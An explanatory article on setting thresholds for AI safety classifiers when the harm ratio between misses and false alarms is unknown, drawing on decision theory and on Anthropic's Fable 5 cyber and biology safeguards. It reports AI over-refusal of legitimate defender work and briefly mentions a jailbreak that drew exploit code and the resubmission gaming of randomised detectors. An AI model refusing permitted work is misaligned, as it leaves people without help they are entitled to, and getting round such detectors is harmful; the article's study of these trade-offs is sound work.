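# Choosing safety classifiers and thresholds when harm weights are unknown

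## What a threshold decides, and why the cost of its errors is hard to state

Companies that run AI systems often place smaller models around them to screen user requests, the system's answers and, where it can use tools, its actions. Such a safety classifier, or *detector*, gives each item a score, which is higher when the item is more likely to be harmful. The operator picks a *threshold* and flags every item that scores at or above it. After a flag, the service may refuse, call in a human reviewer or hand the request to a weaker model.

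Unless the detector separates harmful from harmless items perfectly, no threshold avoids error. A lower threshold lets less harm through but blocks more harmless work. Where to set it depends on how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed harm. The standard theory assumes this number is known, but most developers of AI systems do not have it.

### A service that screens for cyber attacks

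Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is a convenient example because the company has explained its choices in some detail. Skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), detectors check each interaction for potentially harmful cybersecurity tasks. When a detector flags an interaction, the service blocks Fable 5's reply, notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

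In a companion post, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk "dual use" work, such as developing exploits, which professional testers do every day; low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems; and benign work, such as debugging. Anthropic wants to block the first two groups. It also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk group and some benign requests as a "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which amounts to choosing a low threshold.

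Two rates, together called the *operating point*, describe what a threshold does. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that it does not flag. As the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom, the operating point traces out the detector's *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic"), which contains every operating point the detector can reach. The *prevalence*, π, is the share of all items that are harmful.

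Changing a detector's threshold moves it along its ROC curve, while retraining the detector can produce a better curve. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained detector later cut biology-related diversions to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, while still generally firing on harmful and dual-use research. Raising the old detector's threshold would also have reduced false alarms, but it would have caused more misses.

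Developers seldom publish both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it gave only one figure, saying that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct blocks and false alarms. If harmful sessions are rare, it implies a false-alarm rate below roughly 5% per session, but it doesn't limit the miss rate.

Other developers build comparable screens. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI uses a *cascade*, in which a fast classifier picks out content about cybersecurity and passes only that content to a slower reasoning model, which can block the response. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, also known as *probes*, which read the internal activations of the model they guard.

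### The expected cost of a threshold

Let one false alarm cost 1 and one missed harm cost λ, the *harm ratio*. Correct decisions cost nothing. Since a share π of items is harmful and the rest harmless, the expected cost per item, measured in false alarms, is

cost = λ · π · (miss rate) + (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate).

An invented service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, so π = 0.001. At a high threshold, its detector has a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%. At a low threshold, the false-alarm rate is 10% and the miss rate is 2%. The table gives the total cost, measured in false alarms, for three harm ratios. For comparison, it includes two policies that need no detector.

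| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Cost at λ = 1 | Cost at λ = 100 | Cost at λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| High threshold | 19,980 | 100 | 20,080 | 29,980 | 1,019,980 |
| Low threshold | 99,900 | 20 | 99,920 | 101,900 | 299,900 |
| Flag everything | 999,000 | 0 | 999,000 | 999,000 | 999,000 |

The detector and the traffic are the same in every column, but the least harmful policy changes. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the service should switch the detector off. At λ = 100 it should use the high threshold, and at λ = 10,000 the low one.

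Anyone who judges a detector by its accuracy is using the λ = 1 column. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) restates the known result that ranking by accuracy weights both kinds of error equally. Its survey of 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 found that accuracy was the most common metric at two of them. In the invented service, a detector that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate.

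To find the best threshold for a given λ, suppose first that the detector is *calibrated*, meaning that its scores agree with frequencies: of the items it scores 0.8, 80% are harmful. Now take all the items with some score p. Letting them through costs λp per item on average, since a share p of them is harmful. Flagging them costs 1 − p per item. The total cost is the sum over all such groups, and the choice made for one group does not affect the others, so the operator minimises the total by taking the cheaper option in each. Flagging is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ λp, which rearranges to

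p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

Elkan (2001) gave the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. At λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5. At λ = 100 it is 1/101, or just under 1%. At λ = 10,000 it is about 0.0001, so the service should block a request even if only 1 in 5,000 like it is harmful. Anthropic describes the same policy when it says that a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get past its detectors.

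The rule can also be used to infer λ from a threshold. A threshold t on a calibrated detector is optimal only if λ = (1 − t)/t, so an operator who blocks at 0.02 acts as though one miss were as bad as 49 false alarms, even if nobody at the company has discussed that ratio.

The derivation assumes that the scores are calibrated and that the total cost is the sum of the costs for each item. If a detector overstates or understates the risk, the threshold will be in the wrong place. The second assumption fails when a review team can read only a fixed number of flags a day, because each flag then takes the place of another.

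Elkan notes that costs need not be in money and that multiplying them all by the same constant changes no decision, so a single ratio is enough. But he warns that they must all be measured from the same baseline. His example is a well-known dataset on German bank loans, where the cost table lists 0 for turning away a customer who would have defaulted and 1 for turning away a customer who would have repaid. The bank lends nothing in either case, so its cash flow is identical and the two entries should be equal. For a safety detector, the cost of a miss is therefore the difference in outcome between answering a harmful request and blocking it. If there is no difference, λ is zero, and the best policy is to flag nothing.

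### Weights on events and weights on rates

Prevalence is absent from Elkan's threshold because a calibrated probability already takes it into account. It returns as soon as somebody compares error rates, as most published evaluations do. Dividing the cost formula by 1 − π gives

[λπ / (1 − π)] · (miss rate) + (false-alarm rate).

The term in square brackets is the *rate weight*, the weight on the miss rate when the false-alarm rate has weight 1. In the invented service, a harm ratio of λ = 100 gives a rate weight of 100 × 0.001/0.999, or about 0.1. Although one missed harm is a hundred times as bad as one false alarm, a percentage point of miss rate matters only a tenth as much as a percentage point of false-alarm rate, because the first is 10 requests and the second is 9,990. A harm ratio of λ = 10,000 gives a rate weight of about 10.

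So a statement such as "we weight misses five times as heavily" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the five applies to events or to rates. In this service, a weight of five on events gives a rate weight of 0.005, while a weight of five on rates implies a harm ratio of 4,995. The two readings differ by a factor of about a thousand, but the difference disappears on test sets that are half harmful, because the rate weight and the harm ratio are equal at π = 0.5.

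### Why the harm ratio is uncertain

One threshold covers harms of very different sizes, which is part of the difficulty. Elkan notes that costs can vary from case to case. For example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of the payment. The bank can see that amount when it decides, but nobody can see the size of the attack behind a request for exploit code. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) has five levels, and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, the top level is 125 times as bad as the second lowest. An average over such a range depends mostly on the rarest and largest harms, for which there are hardly any data. Anthropic justified blocking nearly everything in biology on the ground that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", which is a reason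 for a large λ but doesn't establish how large.

A missed answer may also have changed nothing. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to other models, and all of them could do it, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the miss gave an attacker almost nothing that other models wouldn't have given, so its cost by Elkan's accounting was close to zero.

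The harm from a missed jailbreak also depends on when it happens. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have given attackers something of great value, but finding it today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it.

The harm from false alarms is hard to measure for a different reason. It is spread across many people, usually in small amounts. Diverting requests to a weaker model reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests in which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself on one benchmark for AI agents, against 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted. The two sets contain different tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much diversion lowers performance.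 The harm is also spread unevenly. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, a much larger effect than the launch figure of under 5% of sessions would suggest.

False alarms can also be serious, since a defender who gets no help during a real intrusion may lose far more than a few minutes. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 interactions from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a false alarm, though the refusals came from language models and not from a separate detector. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for hardening systems against attack.

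These uncertainties compound quickly, as some invented figures show. Suppose a missed answer has between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing an extra $10 million of damage, so its expected cost is between $10 and $1,000. If a false alarm costs its user between 10 cents and $10, the harm ratio can be anything from 1 to 10,000, and Elkan's threshold anything from 0.5 to 0.0001.

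Better data would narrow that range, but the parties would still disagree, because the errors harm them in different ways. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a miss may mean death and a false alarm may mean needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients weigh these harms differently. In the Fable 5 case, the government's order led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. The company lost more than two weeks of sales over a miss that may have done little damage to anyone else. Anthropic responded with a new detector that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. By the company's own account, the detector also flags more harmless coding requests, which affects users who had no part in the decision.

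Some of them think the trade is bad. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported Tim Becker's argument that serious attackers run models on their own machines and that the blocks mainly affect people who defend systems. His argument is strong where attackers can run a model about as capable as the guarded one, but it weakens as the guarded model becomes more capable than theirs. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same underlying model, finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

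### Four states of knowledge about costs

*Setting decision thresholds when operating conditions are uncertain* (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Flach, 2019) distinguishes four situations by what the operator knows about error costs and prevalence when the detector goes into use.

- *Known and fixed.* A factory makes one product, and the cost of an undetected fault never changes. The costs can go straight into training, and a detector that outputs only "yes" or "no" is enough.
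- *Known but changed.* The factory switches to another product and knows the new costs. It needs scores, so that it can move the threshold, and Elkan's rule gives the new position.
- *Partly known.* The operator has an estimate and some idea of how far off it may be.
- *Unknown.* The costs could be anything, and the usual recourse is to average a detector's performance over all possible values.

Their example of partial knowledge is a spam filter whose operator believes that blocking a good message costs $0.28 and letting spam through costs $0.04. The false alarm is the worse error, so λ is 1/7 and the threshold is 0.875. The user's true costs are $0.21 and $0.07, so the threshold should be 0.75. The filter therefore lets through a message with a spam probability of 0.8 that it should have blocked, even though the detector is perfectly calibrated and the operator's λ was off by only a factor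 of 2.3.

Safety work mostly belongs in the last two groups. A developer can sometimes justify a range, say from 100 to 10,000, and decision theory offers several rules for choosing within one. For a new kind of misuse with no record of incidents, even the range may be a guess. Estimates also go out of date with each release. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 in September 2026 because the model's cyber capabilities had grown, but for Opus 5, which is weaker at developing exploits, it set less restrictive detectors and expected roughly 85% fewer interventions than with Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported.

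## What can be decided before any harm ratio is known

An operator who doesn't know λ can still rule out many settings, because some cause more weighted harm than an alternative at every value of λ. The remaining settings divide the possible values of λ into a few intervals, with one setting best in each, so the operator only needs to know which interval λ is in.

### Dominated operating points

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 items a day, 100 of them harmful. Its operator has tested some detectors at various thresholds and is choosing among five operating points. Point A gives about 500 false alarms and 40 misses a day, B gives 2,000 and 16, C gives 10,000 and 6, D gives 3,000 and 20, and E gives 5,000 and 14.

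Measured in false alarms, the daily harm is 2,000 + 16λ for B and 3,000 + 20λ for D. The difference is 1,000 + 4λ, so D does more harm however small or large λ is. One operating point *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both error rates and better on at least one. B dominates D, so the operator can rule out D.

Dominance can't rank the other four points, because each one with fewer misses has more false alarms. It also seldom helps choose between a single detector's thresholds, since lowering a threshold can only add false alarms and remove misses.

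We can also eliminate E, although neither B nor C dominates it. Its total harm is 5,000 + 14λ, which is lower than B's only if λ is above 1,500 and lower than C's only if λ is below 625. No λ meets both conditions, so at least one of B and C always has lower total harm than E.

Randomising also shows this. If the service applies C to a random three-eighths of its items and B to the rest, it averages 5,000 false alarms and 12.25 misses a day, which dominates E. The operator can reach any point on the straight line between B and C by changing the share of items given to C.

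When λ is known, there is no reason to randomise between B and C, because the mixture's loss is a weighted average of their losses and so cannot be lower than both. Randomising helps when the operator has capped false alarms at a number between B's and C's. But if the service picks a classifier at random for every request, an attacker can resubmit a request that C blocks but B allows until it is sent to B.

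### The ROC convex hull

*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2001) turned this kind of elimination into a general method for cases where nobody can state the harm weights or the prevalence precisely. The method uses a chart with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate (1 minus the miss rate) on the vertical axis. Points further up and to the left are better.

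1. Plot every operating point of every detector. Include "flag nothing" at the bottom left and "flag everything" at the top right.
2. Draw the *convex hull* of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Only its upper-left boundary matters. It looks like a string pulled tight over the points from "flag nothing" to "flag everything", and the points where the string bends are the corners.
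3. Convert λ and π into a slope. Points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope is (1 − π)/(λπ), the inverse of the rate weight.
4. Slide a line with that slope in from the top left until it touches the hull. The corner it touches is the cheapest operating point.

Each corner of the hull has the lowest expected harm for a range of slopes, bounded by the slopes of the two hull segments that meet there. In the invented service, the segment from A to B has a slope of about 160 and the segment from B to C has a slope of about 12.5, so B is the best choice for any slope between those two.

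Any point under the hull can be dropped, because some mixture of two corners lies above and to the left of it and is better on both rates. That mixture has lower expected harm than the point, and at least one of the two corners has expected harm no higher than the mixture's. Provost and Fawcett prove that, for any harm weights and prevalence, some corner has the lowest expected harm. They extend the result to any other measure that never gets worse as hits rise or false alarms fall, provided the operator may also use mixtures.

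The operator can therefore keep the detectors that supply corners, discard the rest, and put off choosing among the corners until more is known about λ. A new detector can be discarded unless it extends the hull. The hull doesn't depend on prevalence, because it is built from true and false positive rates.

### Break-even ratios

We can convert each slope into a harm ratio by division. Going from A to B adds 1,500 false alarms and prevents 24 misses, so the two points do equal harm when a miss is as bad as 1,500/24 = 62.5 false alarms. This is their *break-even ratio*. Going from B to C adds 8,000 false alarms and prevents 10 misses, so their break-even ratio is 800. The table also includes the same calculation for the two policies that need no detector.

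| Operating point | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Cost | Share of flags that are correct | Cheapest when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 100 | 100λ | – | below 8.3 |
| A | 500 | 40 | 500 + 40λ | 10.7% | 8.3 to 62.5 |
| B | 2,000 | 16 | 2,000 + 16λ | 4.0% | 62.5 to 800 |
| C | 10,000 | 6 | 10,000 + 6λ | 0.9% | 800 to about 165,000 |
| Flag everything | 999,900 | 0 | 999,900 | 0.01% | above about 165,000 |

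An operator choosing among A, B and C only needs to know whether λ is below, between or above the break-even ratios of 62.5 and 800, which is much easier than estimating its exact value. Two managers who put λ at 1,000 and at 50,000 should both choose C, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 50. A company that can defend a range from 100 to 500 should choose B and can stop estimating. If its range spans both break-even ratios, it needs a further rule for choosing.

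Provost and Fawcett consider a similar case in which harmless items outnumber harmful ones five to one. A false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a miss costs between $200 and $250, so λ is between 10 and 25. In their illustration, one classifier is best over that whole range, and only its threshold needs fine-tuning. They also consider a range of slopes that corresponds to λ between about 1.7 and 10 at the same prevalence, and there three classifiers are each best over part of the range. The effect of an uncertain λ therefore depends on both the width of its range and where the break-even ratios fall.

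B can be the better choice even though only about 4% of its flags are correct (84 out of 2,084). If λ is 200, B's weighted harm is 5,200 a day and A's is 8,500, although the share of correct flags is more than twice as high at A. The comparison depends on the extra flags. If A and B are two thresholds on one detector, moving from A to B adds 1,524 flags, of which 24, or 1.6%, are correct. At λ = 62.5, Elkan's rule puts the threshold at 1/63.5, which is also 1.6%.

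The break-even ratios depend on prevalence. If the service had 50 harmful items a day and the detectors' error rates stayed the same, each move would prevent half as many misses, so the ratios would double to 125 and 1,600. Since λ and π affect the choice only through the rate weight, being unsure of the prevalence by a factor of two has the same effect on the choice as being unsure of λ by a factor of two.

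### How often one classifier is best at every ratio

If a single detector usually supplied the whole hull, the operator could choose it without considering λ and would only have to set its threshold. Provost and Fawcett looked for such detectors in two sets of results. The earlier set covered six medical datasets and six learning methods: two neural networks, two decision trees and two statistical techniques. No method dominated the others on any of the six datasets.

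They ran the second experiment with Ron Kohavi on ten public datasets, each with at least 250 examples. They left out datasets on which decision trees were at least 95% accurate. On each dataset they trained a decision tree, an ensemble of trees, a naive Bayes classifier and several nearest-neighbour classifiers, and they averaged the ROC curves over ten rounds of cross-validation. A single method was best at every slope on only one of the ten datasets. On the Road dataset, naive Bayes was best for slopes below 0.38 and the ensemble was best for steeper ones. On Satimage, four classifiers were each best for some slopes, and the best classifier changed six times across the range.

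Some of those changes are probably noise. Two of the Satimage classifiers differ only in using three neighbours or five, and they trade first place three times, once for a range of slopes as narrow as 2.60 to 3.11. Provost and Fawcett also report that some of the comparisons were very close. The experiments are good evidence that, among these methods, one classifier was rarely best at every slope. But they don't show how much an operator would have lost by using one good classifier throughout, and none of the classifiers screened requests to an AI system.

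### Cost curves

Slopes are hard to judge by eye, particularly when the points crowd against the left edge of the chart, as A, B and C do with false-alarm rates of 0.05%, 0.2% and 1%. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, draw the same information with cost on the vertical axis. Their horizontal axis combines λ and π into one number between 0 and 1:

x = λπ / (λπ + 1 − π).

They then divide the expected cost by what it would be if the detector got every item wrong, which leaves

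normalised cost = x · (miss rate) + (1 − x) · (false-alarm rate).

Each operating point becomes a straight line that runs from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. At any x, the lowest line belongs to the operating point with the lowest normalised cost. The lines for the corners of the ROC hull form the lower edge of the set, which bends at the break-even ratios. The vertical gap between two lines is the difference in normalised cost, which is hard to see on an ROC chart.

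The chart's two diagonals represent the policies that need no detector. A detector is worth using only where its line is below both, and Drummond and Holte show that researchers can easily overlook this. They approximately reproduced part of a published comparison by Domingos, who had tested classifiers at cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. Their decision trees beat both diagonals only for x between 0.28 and 0.75 with one way of resampling the training data, and between 0.25 and 0.82 with another. The ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 fell outside both ranges, so giving every item the same answer would have been better at those ratios than using the trees.

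Drummond and Holte see no need for a logarithmic axis, since x cannot exceed 1, but the chart becomes cramped when harm is rare. In the invented service, the break-even ratios λ = 62.5 and λ = 800 correspond to x = 0.006 and x = 0.074, both in the leftmost 8% of the chart. The chart would be easier to read with λ itself on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale.

Both kinds of chart need only error counts, so they work even when a detector's scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold calculated from λ by formula needs well-calibrated scores. Drummond and Holte compared the two approaches using a naive Bayes classifier on a sonar dataset. When they set the threshold directly from the costs and class frequencies, the classifier did clearly worse than at its best available threshold, except in a narrow range around x = 0.45. Below x = 0.2 and above x = 0.7, it did considerably worse than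 a policy with no detector.

### Measurement error and other limits

When harms are rare, measured error rates are often not the very good estimates that Provost and Fawcett assume. Suppose A, B and C are three thresholds on one detector, and the operator measured them on a single day's traffic with every item correctly labelled. Lowering the threshold from B to C caught 10 more of the 100 harmful items. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 5 to 18, so the break-even ratio of 800 could be anywhere from about 450 to 1,600. The ratio of 62.5 is based on 24 items and could be anywhere from about 45 to 94. The counts of extra false alarms are in the thousands, so they add very little to this uncertainty.

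Whether a point is a corner at all can depend on even fewer items. E missed 14 harmful items. If it had missed 12, it would have been slightly beyond the line from B to C and would have had the lowest loss for λ between 750 and 833. An operator who believed λ was 800 would then have chosen E, expecting a loss of 14,600 a day, compared with 14,800 for either B or C. If E had caught the two extra items by luck, the actual loss would be 16,200 a day.

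Such errors don't cancel out, because the hull is built from the points that did best in the test. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) notes that the hull of a measured ROC curve never lies below the curve itself. It also bounds the error, with one term for each class of examples. With 100 harmful examples, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that the measured curve is within about 14 percentage points of the true one, however many harmless examples there are. Typical errors are smaller than this worst case.

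For this reason, Drummond and Holte recommend testing the chosen corners again on fresh data. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, call the expected loss on the hull an "optimistic (but also unrealistic)" bound. This bound assumes that the operator always picks the best threshold for the conditions.

Drummond and Holte also give a test for whether two detectors really differ. They redraw the test results at random many times, holding the numbers of harmful and harmless items fixed and keeping the two detectors' verdicts on each item together. For each redraw, they compute the difference in cost at every x. Keeping the verdicts together matters because two detectors that tend to fail on the same items can differ reliably even when their separate confidence intervals overlap. One detector may have a significantly lower cost at high values of λ, with no significant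 difference at low values.

A hull also covers only detectors that have already been trained. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010) shows that when a model is too simple for its data, each cost ratio has its own best version, and changing the threshold of one version doesn't reproduce the others. In the paper's example, a straight line separates two overlapping clouds of points. The best line for one extreme cost ratio is at right angles to the best line for the opposite extreme, but changing the threshold only shifts a line without rotating it. Training detectors with different weights on misses may therefore add corners to the hull that no threshold on the existing detectors can reach.

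All of these methods treat every miss as equally harmful. Provost and Fawcett suggest counting more harmful examples several times, but an operator who doesn't know how much harm each miss does can't do that. Dominance also becomes less certain when some misses do more harm than others. B misses 16 harmful items and D misses 20, but if they are different detectors, B's 16 might include the one attack that does most of the damage, while D catches it. This can't happen between two thresholds on the same detector, because every item that gets past the lower threshold also gets past the higher one.

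## Choosing a threshold when the harm ratio is known only within a range

Suppose the operator of the invented service can justify only a range for λ, from 10 to 1,500. Both break-even ratios, 62.5 and 800, fall inside it, so each of the operating points A, B and C does the least total harm for some values of λ in the range. Four rules are suitable for choosing among them, and with these figures three of them lead to B. This agreement is weaker support for B than it seems, because measuring the same harms in a different unit changes the result under most of the rules.

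### Four rules for one range

The table gives each point's daily harm, measured in false alarms, at both ends of the range, and the figures to compare under each rule.

| Operating point | Cost at λ = 10 | Cost at λ = 1,500 | Expected cost | Worst regret | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 60,500 | 12,400 | 41,500 | 3.2 |
| B | 2,160 | 26,000 | 6,760 | 7,000 | 2.4 |
| C | 10,060 | 19,000 | 11,780 | 9,160 | 11.2 |

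Under the *expected-cost* rule, the operator places a probability distribution on λ, called a prior, and picks the point with the lowest average cost. Each point's cost is linear in λ, so its average cost equals its cost at the mean of λ, and only the prior's mean affects the choice. The table uses a log-uniform prior, which makes λ as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. Its mean is (1,500 − 10)/ln(1,500/10), or about 297, and B has the lowest cost at that value. A flat prior has a much higher mean, 755, and B still has the lowest average cost, but only narrowly, at 14,080 to C's 14,530. The operator would choose B under any prior with a mean between 62.5 and 800.

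An operator who doesn't trust any prior can use the *minimax cost* rule, which picks the point with the lowest worst-case cost. Because every point's cost rises with λ, this is the same as assuming that λ is 1,500, the top of its range. The rule therefore picks C, which has a worst-case cost of 19,000.

The *minimax regret* rule picks the option whose largest regret across the range of λ is smallest. An option's regret is its total harm minus the lowest total harm available at the same λ. At λ = 1,500 the best option is C, so an operator who chose A would have a regret of 60,500 − 19,000 = 41,500, measured in false alarms a day. B's largest regret is 7,000, the smallest of the three, so the rule picks B. The *competitive ratio* rule divides by the lowest available harm instead of subtracting it. It also picks B, whose harm is never more than 2.4 times the lowest available, while C's can be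 11.2 times.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer minimax regret to minimax cost. If every option has a high cost in one disaster scenario, minimax cost picks whichever does slightly better in that scenario, even when another does far better in every other scenario. They also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax cost and about 0.329 under minimax regret, a small improvement on problems with no structure.

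### Why the worst regret lies at an end of the range

The table checks regret at only two values of λ. That is enough, for a reason that takes three steps.

1. The cost of any operating point is a straight line in λ.
2. The best attainable cost at each λ is the lowest of these lines. As λ grows, a new line can become the lowest only if it is less steep than the one it replaces. The lower edge therefore gets flatter from left to right, which makes it concave.
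3. Regret is a straight line minus a concave curve, so it is convex. A convex curve over an interval is never higher in the middle than at the higher of its two ends.

B's regret starts at 1,260 at λ = 10, falls to zero at λ = 62.5, stays at zero until λ = 800 and then climbs to 7,000.

The ratio of B's total harm to the lowest attainable total harm also peaks at an end of the range. B's total harm divided by that of any one alternative either rises or falls across the whole range, so each of these quotients peaks at an end. The ratio to the lowest attainable total harm is always the largest of these quotients, so it must peak at an end as well.

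Splitting the traffic between B and C lowers the worst regret further. If C handles 38.5% of items and B the rest, the regret is about 4,300 at either end of the range, compared with a worst regret of 7,000 for B alone. Splitting by account instead of by request makes it harder for an attacker to resubmit an item until it reaches B, though an attacker with many accounts could still do so.

### The unit of cost can change the choice

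So far, a false alarm has had a weight of 1 and a miss a weight of λ. The operator could equally give a miss a weight of 1 and a false alarm a weight of 1/λ, which lies between 1/1,500 and 1/10. This doesn't change the operator's beliefs, and a log-uniform prior on λ is also log-uniform on 1/λ. The table repeats the comparison with harm measured in misses instead of false alarms.

| Operating point | Expected cost | Worst cost | Worst regret | Worst ratio |
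|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.9 | 90 | 27.7 | 3.2 |
| B | 55.6 | 216 | 126 | 2.4 |
| C | 204 | 1,006 | 916 | 11.2 |

The first three rules now select A, the least cautious of the three points. Minimax cost previously selected the most cautious one. Only the ratio rule still selects B.

Which end of the range looks worse for B depends on whether regret is measured in false alarms or missed harms. At λ = 10, B's regret is 1,260 false alarms, or 126 missed harms. At λ = 1,500, it is 7,000 false alarms, or 4.7 missed harms. The order reverses because the operator converts false alarms into missed harms by dividing by λ, which is uncertain. Elkan's observation that multiplying all harm weights by a constant changes no decision doesn't help here, because the multiplier varies across the range.

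Choosing a unit means assuming that the harm of one kind of error is fixed. An operator who counts in false alarms fixes the harm of a false alarm, so a λ of 1,500 means that misses are extremely harmful, and mistakes at the high end of the range matter most. An operator who counts in missed harms fixes the harm of a miss, so a λ of 10 means that false alarms are relatively harmful, and mistakes at the low end matter most. The expected-cost rule has the same problem. Under the prior, the average of λ is 297, but the average of 1/λ is about 0.02, which corresponds to a harm ratio of 50. The break-even ratio between A and B lies between 50 and 297, so the rule's choice between them depends on the unit.

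The ratio rule does not depend on the unit of harm, because dividing one total by another cancels the unit. It is therefore the only one of the four rules that an operator can apply knowing only λ. But it ignores the absolute amount of harm. It treats B's excess at the low end (2,160 against 900) as worse than B's excess at the high end (26,000 against 19,000), even for an operator who is sure that each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm, and for whom the excess is therefore larger at the high end.

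The other three rules need more information than a range for λ. Estimating the cost of each type of error separately, in a unit such as dollars or hours of work, provides it. Suppose a false alarm costs between $1 and $10 and a miss costs between $100 and $1,500, so the harm ratio again runs from 10 to 1,500. With a log-uniform prior on each cost, the means are $3.91 and $517, and the expected daily cost is $16,100 for B, $22,600 for A and $42,200 for C. The worst case is now when both costs are at the top of their ranges, where B costs $44,000, A $65,000 and C $109,000. Regret against any one alternative is linear in each cost, so the maximum regret occurs at one of the four combinations of lowest and highest costs. B has the smallest maximum regret, at $12,600, so all four rules choose B.

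They would not agree for every pair of ranges. If the false alarm's cost were exactly $1, the dollar figures would match the first table, and C would be the minimax-cost choice. Using the outside unit requires the operator to state which of the two costs is uncertain.

For a calibrated detector, minimizing expected harm also gives a threshold directly. It is the mean harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the mean harms of a false alarm and a miss, which here is 3.91/(3.91 + 517), or 0.75%. The two harms needn't be independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

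### What a wrong estimate costs

Many operators won't apply any of these rules. They will settle on one figure for λ and set the threshold as though it were exact. A single mistake of this kind can be tiny. In the spam example from Ferri and colleagues, delivering the message really costs 0.8 × $0.07 = 5.6 cents on average and blocking it costs 0.2 × $0.21 = 4.2 cents, so the operator's error costs 1.4 cents. (The published text gives "ham" as the right verdict under the true costs, which must be a slip, since the inequality printed beside it shows that blocking is cheaper.)

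To study such errors in general, Ferri and colleagues describe costs by the proportion c, the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs. In terms of the harm ratio, c = 1/(1 + λ), which is also Elkan's threshold. The operator sees only an estimate of c. The model draws that estimate from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters

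α = cγ + 1 and β = (1 − c)γ + 1.

The most likely estimate is the true c, and γ measures how reliable the estimates are. The estimate is exact when γ = ∞, but when γ = 0 it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, so it contains no information about c.

Three practical methods turn the estimate into a threshold. The *score-driven* method follows Elkan's rule by setting the threshold at the estimated c. The *train-optimal* method uses the threshold that would have given the lowest loss on the training data at that c. The *rate-driven* method flags a share 1 − c of all items, which makes it unusable when harm is rare, because at λ = 99 it would flag 99% of the traffic.

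When the estimates of c are useless, the theory gives exact penalties, averaged over all values of c. The rate-driven loss rises by 1/6. The score-driven loss rises from the detector's mean squared error to its mean absolute error. The loss from truly optimal thresholds doubles. The doubling appears even for a single item that the detector correctly scores at p, its probability of harm, with the two error costs scaled to add up to 2. An operator who knows c loses p(1 − p) on average. With a random threshold, the detector flags the item with probability p whatever the costs are, so the average loss is 2p(1 − p).

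Ferri and colleagues tested 12 types of model, two of them baselines, on 26 public datasets. They split each dataset in half ten times, trained 3,120 models and measured their losses at 1,001 values of c. When c was known exactly, neither of the two leading methods, score-driven and train-optimal thresholds, was better overall. Naive Bayes, whose probabilities were badly calibrated, had an average loss of 0.183 with score-driven thresholds and 0.145 with train-optimal ones. Unpruned decision trees did better with score-driven thresholds (0.142, against 0.159 with train-optimal ones) because thresholds picked on the training data overfitted it.

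Moderate errors in c raised the losses gradually and hardly changed the ranking of the models. When the estimates were pure noise, losses generally rose more with train-optimal thresholds than with score-driven ones. The best model in that case was a support vector machine (a classifier that separates the classes with a boundary) that output only "yes" or "no". With score-driven thresholds, its average loss was 0.188 at every level of noise, because no threshold between 0 and 1 changes a yes-or-no output. With exact costs, it was the second-worst model, and a version that output probabilities had an average loss of only 0.138.

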